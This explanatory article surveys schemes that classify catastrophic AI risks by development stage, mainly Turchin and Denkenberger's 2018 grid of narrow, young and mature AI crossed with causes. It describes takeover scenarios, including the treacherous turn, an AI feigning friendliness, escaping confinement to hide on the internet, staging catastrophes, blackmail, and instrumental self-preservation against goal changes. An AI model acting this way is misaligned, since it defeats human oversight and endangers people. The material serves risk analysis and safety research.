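# Classifying AI catastrophic risks by the development stage of the AI system

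## What these classifications sort and where they came from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have described dozens of ways it could destroy human civilization. A classification of AI catastrophic risks groups these scenarios by a shared property, such as the cause of the harm or whether anybody intended it. A small body of work from 2015 to 2018 groups them instead by how far AI has developed when the catastrophe happens. The fullest version is by Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation, and David Denkenberger, of Tennessee State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. Their *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts several dozen scenarios by whether they involve narrow AI, young AI that is improving itself, or mature AI that controls the world, and also by who or what causes the disaster.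 They argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power, and that safety work must therefore differ by level.

Nobody has data on catastrophes of this kind, but Turchin and Denkenberger give a Bayesian reason for classifying them. Anyone who wants to assign probabilities to hypotheses must first list them, and a scenario missing from the list gets no probability at all. Turchin and Denkenberger also wanted to recover "orphaned" risks, which were once described but dropped out of discussion, either because other risks became more fashionable or because rival groups of researchers were in conflict. A grid helps with this because an empty cell prompts researchers to look for a risk that might belong there. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin and colleagues (2018) give similar reasons for classifying global risks in general. They expect their scheme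 to help set priorities for research and policy and to expose gaps in knowledge.

The 2018 list cannot fully support the Bayesian argument. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities to future work, concede that some of the most serious risks are probably missing, and deliberately omit some items that might give terrorists ideas. A set of hypotheses based on the list would therefore need to assign a large probability to unlisted scenarios. The length of the list also does not measure the danger, because splitting one scenario into two adds no risk. If the list shows that no single remedy will suffice, the reason is that the scenarios work by different mechanisms.

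### What counts as a catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophic outcome of AI as a global catastrophe that results in human extinction or the end of civilization. This threshold is higher than in some other definitions of global catastrophic risk, which start at ten million deaths.

The definition is also narrower than "existential risk", a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002) and that covers drastic damage to humanity's future potential as well as extinction. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. Turchin and Denkenberger do not use that wider category. They also exclude suffering risks, or s-risks, which are futures containing suffering on an astronomical scale; "mind crime", meaning pain inside a computer simulation; the distortion of human values; and the death of alien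 civilizations through human actions. Among milder harms, they leave out accidents with self-driving cars and technological unemployment.

These exclusions give every stage the same test, whether civilization survives. Turchin and Denkenberger do not apply it strictly. They bring back unemployment as the start of a longer process in which human labour loses its value and machines gradually displace people, and dictatorship as a fragile order that might collapse. Both fit the definition if read as causes of extinction or collapse. Some of the entries for mature AI do not fit even then. An AI that keeps everyone alive and artificially content has not ended the species or, in any obvious sense, civilization, and Turchin and Denkenberger themselves describe such failures as subtler than the destruction of civilization. The definition therefore works best for the earlier stages, where the feared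 events are wars, pandemics and infrastructure failures.

### The ideas behind the storyline

Classifying risks by development stage assumes an account of how AI develops. The oldest part of that account is an argument I. J. Good made in 1965, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) places at the beginning of the field's history. A machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, restates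 the argument with a weaker premise. In its version, the machine need only be smart enough to make itself smarter, after which it will notice further opportunities for improvement.

This process is usually called recursive self-improvement: an AI repeatedly improves itself, and each gain helps to produce the next. Whether it explodes depends on the size of the later gains. Suppose a first improvement of size 1 makes possible a second of size *k*, which makes possible a third of size *k*², and so on. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1 and grows without limit if *k* is 1 or more. Good's argument shows that the series can begin, but not that *k* stays high as the easy improvements run out. Even if *k* is high, the speed is uncertain because an AI has to test each new version of itself, a difficulty that Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge.

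Speed is what the word "takeoff" describes. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. In the usual contrast, a hard takeoff gives one AI control of the world within weeks or months, whereas in a soft takeoff many AIs develop side by side over years. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that this contrast mixes two variables, the duration of the process and the number of competing projects, and that the number may matter more. They accordingly define a hard takeoff by its speed alone. (They are not consistent about the figure: elsewhere in the same article a hard takeoff lasts days or weeks.)

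The baseline story ends with a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton does not have to be a machine. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces could qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. They can solve coordination problems such as arms races, but if one goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. In the stage-based classification, the singleton is a superintelligent AI that has usually won its position through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead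 large enough to take control of the world.

The standard illustration of why an AI would seek such a position is the "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. The example relies on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent system need not have kinder aims. It also relies on convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that serve almost any final goal. Burden traces these to Stephen Omohundro, who listed self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and resisting changes to the system's goals. Self-preservation, for example, is useful whether the system's goal is to make paperclips or cure diseases, because it can do neither if it no longer exists.

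Burden also notes that this reasoning assumes an AI maximizes expected utility, meaning it chooses whichever action scores highest on a fixed measure of value, averaged over the possible outcomes. Humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously behave this way, so general intelligence does not require it. Whether superintelligence does is unclear. If advanced systems pursue goals less single-mindedly, they would have a weaker incentive to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and there would be less reason to expect conflict during takeoff.

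The last borrowed idea is the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that had seemed cooperative acts against its makers. If the AI's goals conflict with theirs while they can still switch it off, open resistance would fail, so cooperation serves its goals better until it is strong enough to win. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, describes such a system as one that appears benign for years and can pass every relevant test. Good behaviour in a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of how the same AI will behave once it is strong, which is one reason to treat levels of power separately.

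### From a storyline to a map

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom assembled these ideas into the sequence that the later classifications divide up. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* by warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. The chapter appeared in 2008 in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience.

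As Turchin and Denkenberger summarize the two works, AI power grows steadily until one system crosses the threshold of self-improvement. That system then outperforms its rivals by many orders of magnitude and becomes a singleton. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought the first successful team would most likely have a long lead over the others. They based this forecast on argument, without any observed case of takeoff. Turchin and Denkenberger use this scenario as a baseline but allow for departures from it, such as several AIs taking off together or an AI rising through collaboration with a large state.

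In *A Map: Typology of Human Extinction Risks*, Turchin (2015) recalls compiling around 100 ways in which humanity might end, not all of them really dangerous, and rearranging them into something like a periodic table. He then did the same for AI. He showed the result in June 2015 at a Moscow meetup of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, and posted it in English the following month. *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* (Turchin, 2015), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, lists as its sources Yudkowsky's chapter, the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*, the blog of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit, and some of Turchin's own ideas. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished the text under a title that put the number of ways at 55.

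The map already has the outline of the later article. AI can cause extinction before it starts to improve itself, during takeoff while it breaks out of confinement, or after it has taken over the world and begins to pursue goals that are hostile or subtly flawed. The map also includes halting, where the AI stops because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem about its goals. Turchin took the idea of halting partly from hitthelimit, whose author argued that a sufficiently powerful optimizer would complete any task in finite time and then have nothing left to do.

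One passage in the map explains better than the article does why level of power might matter so much. Following Goertzel, Turchin supposes that an AI would acquire bad goals before it began to improve itself. People would then have a short period in which the AI had bad goals but could not yet hide them. Turchin doubts that people could rely on this period, because many goals are harmless on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are good, a trillion are useless, and 10³⁰ are an existential risk. On this view, an AI could become dangerous by gaining power without its goal changing, so inspection at an early stage might find nothing wrong.

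Within months, in November 2015, Yampolskiy cited the map as a review of the undesirable behaviours AGI can show at different stages of its development. He also offered his own matrix, which sorts systems by the cause of the danger and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. A year later, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) distinguished two levels of capability. They argued that safety failures of narrow AI are about as serious as cybersecurity failures, whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system might be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Turchin and Denkenberger instead treat narrow AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe in its own right.

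### The 2018 article and its neighbours

Turchin and Denkenberger developed the map into an article alongside several related texts. *Levels of self-improvement*, a 2017 manuscript, supplies the premises that testing slows self-improvement and that an AI which collaborates with its owners has an advantage over one that must hide and fight. Another 2017 manuscript, written with Brian Green, deals with simultaneous pandemics. They also cite two of their own texts from 2018, one on military AI as a convergent goal and one on whether autonomous weapons could wipe out humanity. Several steps in the article thus rest on their own work, which was still unpublished at the time, and agreement among these texts adds little support. *AI & Society* published the article online on 3 May 2018 and included it in the first issue of 2020, so some bibliographies list it as Turchin and Denkenberger (2020).

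Turchin and Denkenberger present their 2018 article as a response to a public debate that, they write, clusters around two extremes: mild risks such as unemployment, and extinction caused by a paperclip maximizer. They offer no survey of the debate, and their own literature review cites researchers who had studied risks between these extremes. Kaj Sotala, for example, had described how an AI might gain a decisive advantage without improving itself. Their complaint is more convincing as a claim that such risks received too little attention than as a claim that nobody had thought of them. It also applies to Turchin's own earlier work, since his 2015 map called failures before self-improvement "unlikely". The 2018 abstract repeats the map's opening almost word for word but omits that remark. By then, Turchin and Denkenberger considered the neglect of viruses equipped with narrow AI, and of early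 self-improving AI, especially worrying because these risks are nearer in time and methods for aligning advanced AI would not remove them.

Few other schemes from 2017 and 2018 sort catastrophes by the capability of the AI. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum instead used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures, including failures of protection, that lead to disaster. Avin and colleagues sorted all kinds of global risks by the critical systems they affect, how they spread and how prevention fails. The division into stages of AI development is largely the work of Turchin and Denkenberger, and few other researchers were involved. Yampolskiy thanked Turchin and Baum for comments on his 2015 taxonomy, Turchin and Denkenberger thanked Yampolskiy and Baum for ideas in theirs, and Yampolskiy edited the volume that contains their chapter on military AI.

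## What counts as a development stage

Turchin and Denkenberger divide the growth of AI power into three stages. Narrow AI is strong in some domains and does not improve itself. Young AI improves itself and is somewhat more capable than most people, but it cannot yet overpower all opposition. Mature AI is a superintelligence that holds global power and can pursue its final goals. These stages are periods in the history of the technology, so a company can design, test and sell a product entirely within the narrow AI stage.

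They present the middle stage as their addition to Yudkowsky and Bostrom's storyline. They split the three stages into eight sub-stages and expect AI to skip some of the young AI sub-stages in some scenarios.

| Stage | Sub-stage | Definition | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Current narrow AI | Systems that play games, drive cars or do other particular tasks, and do not improve themselves | Ability |
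| Narrow AI | Robotic brains | Systems expected soon after 2018, with some natural language and other capabilities, in cars, military drones or home robots | Ability |
| Young AI | Seed AI | AI near human level in the earliest stages of self-improvement, probably with its makers' help | Ability |
| Young AI | Treacherous turn | The moment when an AI rebels against its makers | Event |
| Young AI | Jailed AI | AI that has rebelled but has not escaped its makers' control | Situation |
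| Young AI | Hidden AI | AI that has escaped into the internet but lacks the power to take over the Earth | Situation |
| Mature AI | Singleton AI | AI that has taken over the Earth | Position of power |
| Mature AI | Galactic AI | The long-term result, an AI that has spread beyond the Earth | Position of power |

Turchin and Denkenberger do not apply these boundaries consistently. In the grid that summarizes their scheme, they rename seed AI "human-level AI", a name that does not imply self-improvement. When they discuss hard takeoff, they start the young AI stage at the treacherous turn, so a seed AI that still works with its makers would not yet count as young. In practice, their "narrow AI" covers almost all AI that does not improve itself, including AI of human-level intelligence such as an uploaded human mind, which is not narrow in any ordinary sense.

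An earlier version of the list, in their manuscript on self-improvement, had no separate entry for the treacherous turn and used it only as the boundary between seed AI and confined AI. That version was more consistent, because the turn is a moment and an AI cannot remain in it.

### Bostrom's phases of a takeover

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also breaks a takeover into steps. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarizes four of them. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a seed AI that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the seed AI takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. In the covert preparation phase, the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control. In the overt implementation phase, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps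 beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

Most of the sub-stages of young AI have a counterpart here, but the order is different. Bostrom's AI goes through its intelligence explosion first and hides afterwards, as a superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger's hidden AI is only somewhat above human level, and it hides to become stronger. A weaker AI may have to act earlier and with cruder means than a hidden superintelligence, which can wait and choose its method. Turchin and Denkenberger also consider Bostrom's order possible, since they think an AI might cooperate with its owners until it was a superintelligence and only then turn on them. Such an AI would never have been jailed or hidden while it was young.

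The two sequences also describe different things. Bostrom follows one system through one takeover, while Turchin and Denkenberger turn a similar scenario into a series of ages. Dividing time into ages works well only if one AI is far ahead of the others. If ten companies had AI near human level, one system might be hiding on the internet while the other nine were still at the seed stage, and it would be unclear which age the world was in.

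### Ability, situation and position

The last column of the table mixes several kinds of criteria. Narrow AI and seed AI are levels of ability. "Jailed" and "hidden" describe where an AI is and who controls it. "Singleton" describes how much of the world it controls. In the baseline story, these change together as the AI becomes more able, breaks out and then takes over, but in other scenarios one can change without the others.

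A superintelligence that its makers have confined fits none of the defined stages, because it is too capable to count as young and too powerless to count as mature. Several superintelligent AIs that share the world after a soft takeoff also fit none of them. Turchin and Denkenberger place a cold war between two AIs in the row for singleton AI, but a world with two rivals of equal strength has no singleton in Bostrom's sense.

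An agent's power can also exceed what its abilities alone would give it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the secret service of a nuclear superpower could use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it could combine the AI with the armed forces, surveillance and money it already had. Similarly, according to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thought that a patient and well-coordinated singleton without opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. Having no rivals would largely make up for its lack of superior intelligence.

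The most important case for risk is an AI that has the abilities of a hidden AI but runs on its developer's computers and does what people ask. Turchin and Denkenberger derive the behaviour of young AI from its limited abilities and the severe time pressure it is under, because its owners might switch it off and rival AIs might overtake it. A capability test can detect only the limited abilities. The time pressure depends on whether the AI has goals that its owners would obstruct and whether it faces a threat. Without that pressure, there is much less reason to expect an AI of this kind to use the quickest and most brutal means.

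This does not mean the AI is safe. Its situation could change in a day, for instance if its owners decided to replace it or a thief copied it onto other machines. The AI would then be at a more dangerous stage without being any more capable, so measuring its abilities would not reveal the change. Safety assessments therefore need to record separately what an AI can do, who controls it and what it controls.

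### Ranking AI on one scale

To order the stages, Turchin and Denkenberger assume that AI systems can be ranked by power on a single scale, that their power rises over time, and that self-improvement marks a threshold along the way.

Turchin and Denkenberger's own manuscript on self-improvement contains a good argument against a single scale. They compare an AI that completes ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100 with another that completes nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails badly on the tenth. The two have about the same average performance, but the first would be better for driving a car and the second for scientific research. They conclude that no single number or curve can measure an AI's intelligence. The right measure is a distribution, which gives the probability that the AI will solve each possible task.

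Systems cannot always be ranked by their distributions of success across tasks. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that a system solves task *t*, one system is better than another without qualification only if its *p*(*t*) is at least as high for every task and higher for some. Otherwise the order depends on how much each task counts. For example, system A might solve 90% of programming problems and 30% of biology problems, while system B solves 50% and 60%. With equal weights, A averages 60% and B averages 55%. If biology counts double, B averages about 57% and A averages 50%. Someone worried about an engineered pandemic might reasonably prefer the second set of weights.

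One possible reply is Bostrom's view that some skills can produce others. *Superintelligence 8* explains that he expected AI systems to have very different skill profiles, but thought an AI that was very good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked. On this view, unevenness matters less as an AI grows stronger. The reply works only for an AI that starts with the right skill and is free to use it, and even then it concerns intelligence more than power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the great power humans gained from a comparatively small increase in brain size, but Davis answered that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had brought no such gain.

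### Levels of AGI and its critics

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) separates two of the things that the stages in the 2018 scheme combine. It rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults with the relevant skill, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, counts as superhuman narrow AI, and a good grammar checker as expert narrow AI. The 2018 scheme would class both as current narrow AI.

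Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by the role that AI plays in a person's work, and list risks for each role. An AI used as a tool may cause people to lose skills. People may trust an AI consultant too much or be manipulated by it. They may become emotionally attached to an AI collaborator, and an AI that leads the work while people assist may displace labour on a large scale. Misalignment and the concentration of power appear only at the highest level, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" these roles, but designers and users decide which to adopt. The same highly capable AI therefore brings different risks when people use it only as a tool than when it acts alone.

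This is close to the distinction between ability and situation, but it does not cover everything in the 2018 scheme. In this framework, people grant autonomy, whereas a jailed AI seeks autonomy that nobody has granted and a hidden AI has already taken it. Morris and colleagues also partly order risks by ability, since they expect extreme risks to come mainly from exceptional AGI and superintelligence, and most risks below expert AGI to come from human actions. They add that the order in which an AI acquires skills may matter. For example, an AI that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

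The main criticism of the framework concerns generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees, and they grade it on six levels instead of classing systems as narrow or general. They also grade autonomy, goal complexity, and efficacy (a system's capacity to affect its environment). On their scales, a Waymo self-driving car has more autonomy than the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools (4 versus 3) but less generality (2 versus 3), so neither system is ahead overall.

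The criticism applies more to the two-column table of Morris and colleagues than to their concept. They define generality as a range of tasks, which allows for degrees, and they leave open what share of tasks a system must master to count as general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports treating autonomy separately but argues that the percentiles must be specified further before anyone can assign a system to a level. The result could change depending on which tasks are chosen and which people the system is compared with.

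Later work measures abilities separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition, and proposes testing AI on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result is a profile with no overall score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) also tests separate abilities but combines the results into an "AGI score" from 0% to 100%. Combining them loses less information the more closely the abilities rise and fall together.

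### What benchmark scores show

The best evidence for a single scale comes from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines the results of many benchmarks into one measure, and the research organization Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from the statistics of exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In the simplest version, the expected score of a model with ability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is *σ*(*C* − *D*), where *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

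According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and Epoch AI sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities rose linearly over time, although their method used no information about dates. The index thus supports both a common scale and a steady rise in capabilities. But because the method assumes that each model has a single ability, it can show that one number is a useful summary but can't be used to detect a second dimension.

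Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for further dimensions in a leaderboard captured in July 2026. The leaderboard covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, but the main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. Scores on different benchmarks were strongly correlated (0.79 on average). Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. By the standard criteria, there was only one such factor. When Zhu extracted three, the leading one still accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Part of this reflects general progress, since newer models tend to do better on everything. Removing the effect of release date lowered the share to just under 60%.

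Zhu also withheld one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. With the linear methods that fitted best, several factors predicted the missing scores better than one did, but they reduced mean squared error by only 0.037 on scores with a variance of 1. The result reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore leaves out some information about what a model can do, but not much.

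Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a larger change. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onward, when models trained for long chains of reasoning arrived. The newer models seemed to differ in whether they excelled at extended reasoning or at broad recall. The comparison covers eight earlier models and four later ones, so it can only suggest a trend towards specialization. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

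A single scale is therefore a fair summary of language models' average ability, but it is less useful for classifying catastrophes. These models all come from similar methods and overlapping training data, and their developers compete on the same tests, which may partly explain why the scores move together. The correlations provide little evidence about the drones, cars and game-playing programs that make up much of the narrow stage. An average can also hide the one skill, such as hacking or virology, that a particular catastrophe depends on. No benchmark in these studies measures how many computers, factories or weapons an AI controls.

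### Time and the threshold of self-improvement

Power rises with time among the most advanced models, but not with every new model, because companies also release small and cheap ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation along the leading factor. Systems of very different power therefore coexist, and the arrival of young AI would not remove narrow AI or its risks.

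An AI's situation and position do not have to move forward. Owners might recapture a hidden AI, and a singleton might halt. Turchin and Denkenberger also consider a world where technical difficulties or a permanent ban prevent superhuman AI and development stops at human level.

Self-improvement is a weak boundary between narrow AI and seed AI. Turchin and Denkenberger describe Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, as the first self-improving AI. Eurisko therefore falls outside the definition of narrow AI, yet nobody would call it more capable than most people. They also list among the risks of narrow AI a ransomware virus they call self-improving, which pays people to add to its capabilities. Seed AI is also supposed to improve itself with human help, so it must differ from the virus in its general ability rather than in how it improves.

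An AI can also become dangerous without crossing the threshold. In their manuscript, Turchin and Denkenberger count about 30 ways to improve an AI, from faster hardware to better learning. If each only doubled its performance and the gains multiplied, the total improvement would be 2³⁰, or more than a billionfold, without any recursive effect. This estimate is generous because two improvements may remove the same bottleneck, in which case their gains would not multiply. AlphaZero is a better-supported example. It reached superhuman strength at board games by learning from hours of play against itself, without redesigning itself. An AI that does cross the threshold may still not take off, because its later gains may shrink.

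Other writers draw the main line between stages elsewhere. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and finds that many define AI by comparison with human abilities. Some instead refer to inner states, and one separates the short term from the long term at the point when AI becomes self-conscious. But nobody knows how to detect consciousness, and an AI would not need it to gain power. Self-improvement is a more useful boundary, even if a rough one, because it is easier to observe.

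### Where a frontier model of late 2026 belongs

The most advanced language models of late 2026 work across many fields and carry out tasks as agents. AI companies increasingly use them to write code and do research for their next models, although people still do part of that work. No sub-stage in the 2018 list describes this combination well.

Such a model could arguably be called narrow AI. It is not narrow in the ordinary sense, but Turchin and Denkenberger include in their discussion of the narrow stage what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called "prosaic AI", a powerful system made from existing techniques, mainly neural networks, with a limited ability to improve itself. That describes a language model well. In their manuscript, a seed AI must also have a model of itself, be able to read and rewrite its own code, and conclude that its final goal requires self-improvement. A language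 model that works on its successor because engineers told it to has not met the last condition.

A model that improves its successor arguably counts as seed AI under Turchin and Denkenberger's shorter definition, which requires only the earliest stages of self-improvement, probably with human help, at about human level. In their account, self-improvement would normally happen by building a successor. They argue that a program cannot safely rewrite code while running it, so a self-improving AI would usually build a new version, test it and hand over to it.

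An AI system's development stage depends on what one counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with its tools, because testing the model alone would not show how it performs in use. Turchin and Denkenberger go further in their manuscript and suggest treating an AI and the people who work on it as one self-improving unit. They give Google as an example, because it had built neural networks that could design other neural networks but still needed people at many steps. On this view, an AI company in 2026 together with its models is at the seed stage, even though a model by itself still resembles prosaic AI. The company is the better unit for questions about the speed of progress, because its people and models together could produce rapid gains whether or not the model has a goal of improving itself.

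Acting as an agent does not move a model to a later development stage. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI, for instance, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Such an agent has the autonomy that its developer or user has given it. The later sub-stages of young AI require an AI that pursues a goal against the will of its makers. If a company sells access to a model and can withdraw that access at any time, the model is neither jailed nor hidden as the definitions use those terms.

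A frontier model of late 2026 therefore belongs at the lower edge of the seed sub-stage if the company around it counts as part of the system, and just below that edge otherwise. The risks of narrow AI still apply to it, since people can misuse its abilities at any stage. The risks of a jailed or hidden AI would apply only after a change in its goals or in who controls it, and either change could happen without a higher benchmark score.

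## Who causes the catastrophe, and how the full table works

The same AI model might be used by a terrorist, malfunction or turn against its makers, so its development stage does not determine who would cause a catastrophe with it. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore add a second dimension, the agency axis, which records who or what causes the disaster. They expect the stage to indicate how much time people have to prepare a defence, and the agency axis to indicate whether to direct it at scientists, nation states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

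### From error and terror to ten causes

The axis grew out of a distinction between "error", destroying the world by accident, and "terror", destroying it on purpose. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, finds the distinction in the work of the astronomer Martin Rees and in Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but said little about the people who might use them.

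*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool as any technology an agent can use for its ends. A catastrophe normally needs both, so a peaceful species with many doomsday technologies might be safer than a warlike species with only one. Torres argues that few agents would cause human extinction deliberately, because they would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die themselves. Most states and political terrorists want to survive. Far more agents could cause extinction by mistake, including through a deliberate attack that does more harm than they intended. For example, a state that used nuclear weapons to gain regional power might misjudge how many would cause a nuclear winter.

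Torres also applied this scheme to AI, classing narrow AI as a tool and AI of human-level intelligence or above as "an agent in its own right". Turchin and Denkenberger likewise treat AI as gradually becoming an agent, and they add two causes that are neither plain accident nor malice.

One possible cause is a person who accepts a small chance of disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist whose dangerous experiment would bring fame, or the owner of an AI company who puts profit before safety. Turchin and Denkenberger put "rational" in quotation marks when they describe such people, because these people ignore how many others are taking similar risks. If 100 people each independently take a 1% risk of destroying the world, the chance that it survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

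The other added cause is the interaction of many agents, as in an arms race. Suppose two AI developers can each be careful or rush. Each gains 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush, while a developer that rushes alone gains 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Rushing gains a developer 1 more whatever its rival does, so both rush and each gets 1 instead of 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that regulating any one agent would not prevent this kind of harm, but measures affecting all of society might.

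The finished axis has ten columns. Three cover human causes: error, such as a wrong command to a robotic army; terror, such as an attack with swarms of killer drones; and risk-taking, such as the early adoption of untested AI. Another covers an AI's own errors and bugs, which might make a singleton halt.

Three more columns describe a bad relationship between an AI and people. A non-aligned AI, such as the paperclip maximizer, has goals unrelated to human values. A wrongly aligned AI misinterprets those values. For example, the "smile maximizer" is told to maximize happiness and covers the universe with smiley faces. An AI may be aligned with malevolent people, such as a hacker who gives it the goal of killing everyone.

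The column for many agents includes an automated economy that gradually pushes people out of existence. The last two columns are for cases without agency. The first covers tool AI, which people use as an instrument, and oracle AI, which only answers questions. Examples in this column include a superaddictive drug developed with narrow AI. The second covers catastrophes that happen because AI is absent.

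The column for many agents partly anticipates Jones's criticism that "error and terror" neglects the institutions and systems in which individuals act. Jones also cites a 2020 scheme by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg that includes "latent" risks, in which many people cause global damage without knowing it, as they did by burning fossil fuels before scientists understood global warming. The agency axis has no separate place for these risks. *Agents of Doom*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, quotes Luke Kemp, who traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power". If Kemp is right, human risk-taking deserves more attention than terror. Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) suggests combining the two approaches.

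In practice, the causes also overlap. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents usually have several causes, but they think most have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on it. That contributor can be hard to pick, even in their own example. They cite the crash of an Uber self-driving car both as human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road, and as evidence that the AI needed to recognize pedestrians better. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids this choice by recording separately whether anyone intended the harm, whether it came from people, AI or both, and whether one agent or several were involved.

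### Reading the grid

The eight sub-stages and ten causes make 80 cells. Turchin and Denkenberger give an "iconic example" for 26 of them, shortened in the table below.

| Sub-stage | Human error | Human terror | Human risk-taking | AI errors and bugs | Non-aligned AI | Wrongly aligned AI | AI aligned with malevolent people | Many agents | Tool or oracle AI | Absence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
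| Current narrow AI | Infrastructure accident | Dangerous biotech | Decisive advantage | – | – | – | – | Unemployment | New weapons | – |
| Robotic brains | Wrong command to army | Drone swarms | Untested AI | Ransomware | – | – | – | Economy without people | Addictive drug | Other risks unchecked |
| Human-level (seed) AI | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Robots replace people | – | Unconscious simulations replace people |
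| Treacherous turn | – | – | – | – | Killing for domination | – | Doomsday blackmail | – | – | – |
| Jailed AI | – | – | – | – | Catastrophe staged to escape | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hidden AI | – | – | – | – | People used as material | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singleton AI | – | – | – | Halting | Paperclips | Smiles | Evil AI | Cold war of two AIs | – | AI ignores people |
| Galactic AI | – | – | – | Philosophical breakdown | – | – | – | Alien AI attack | – | – |

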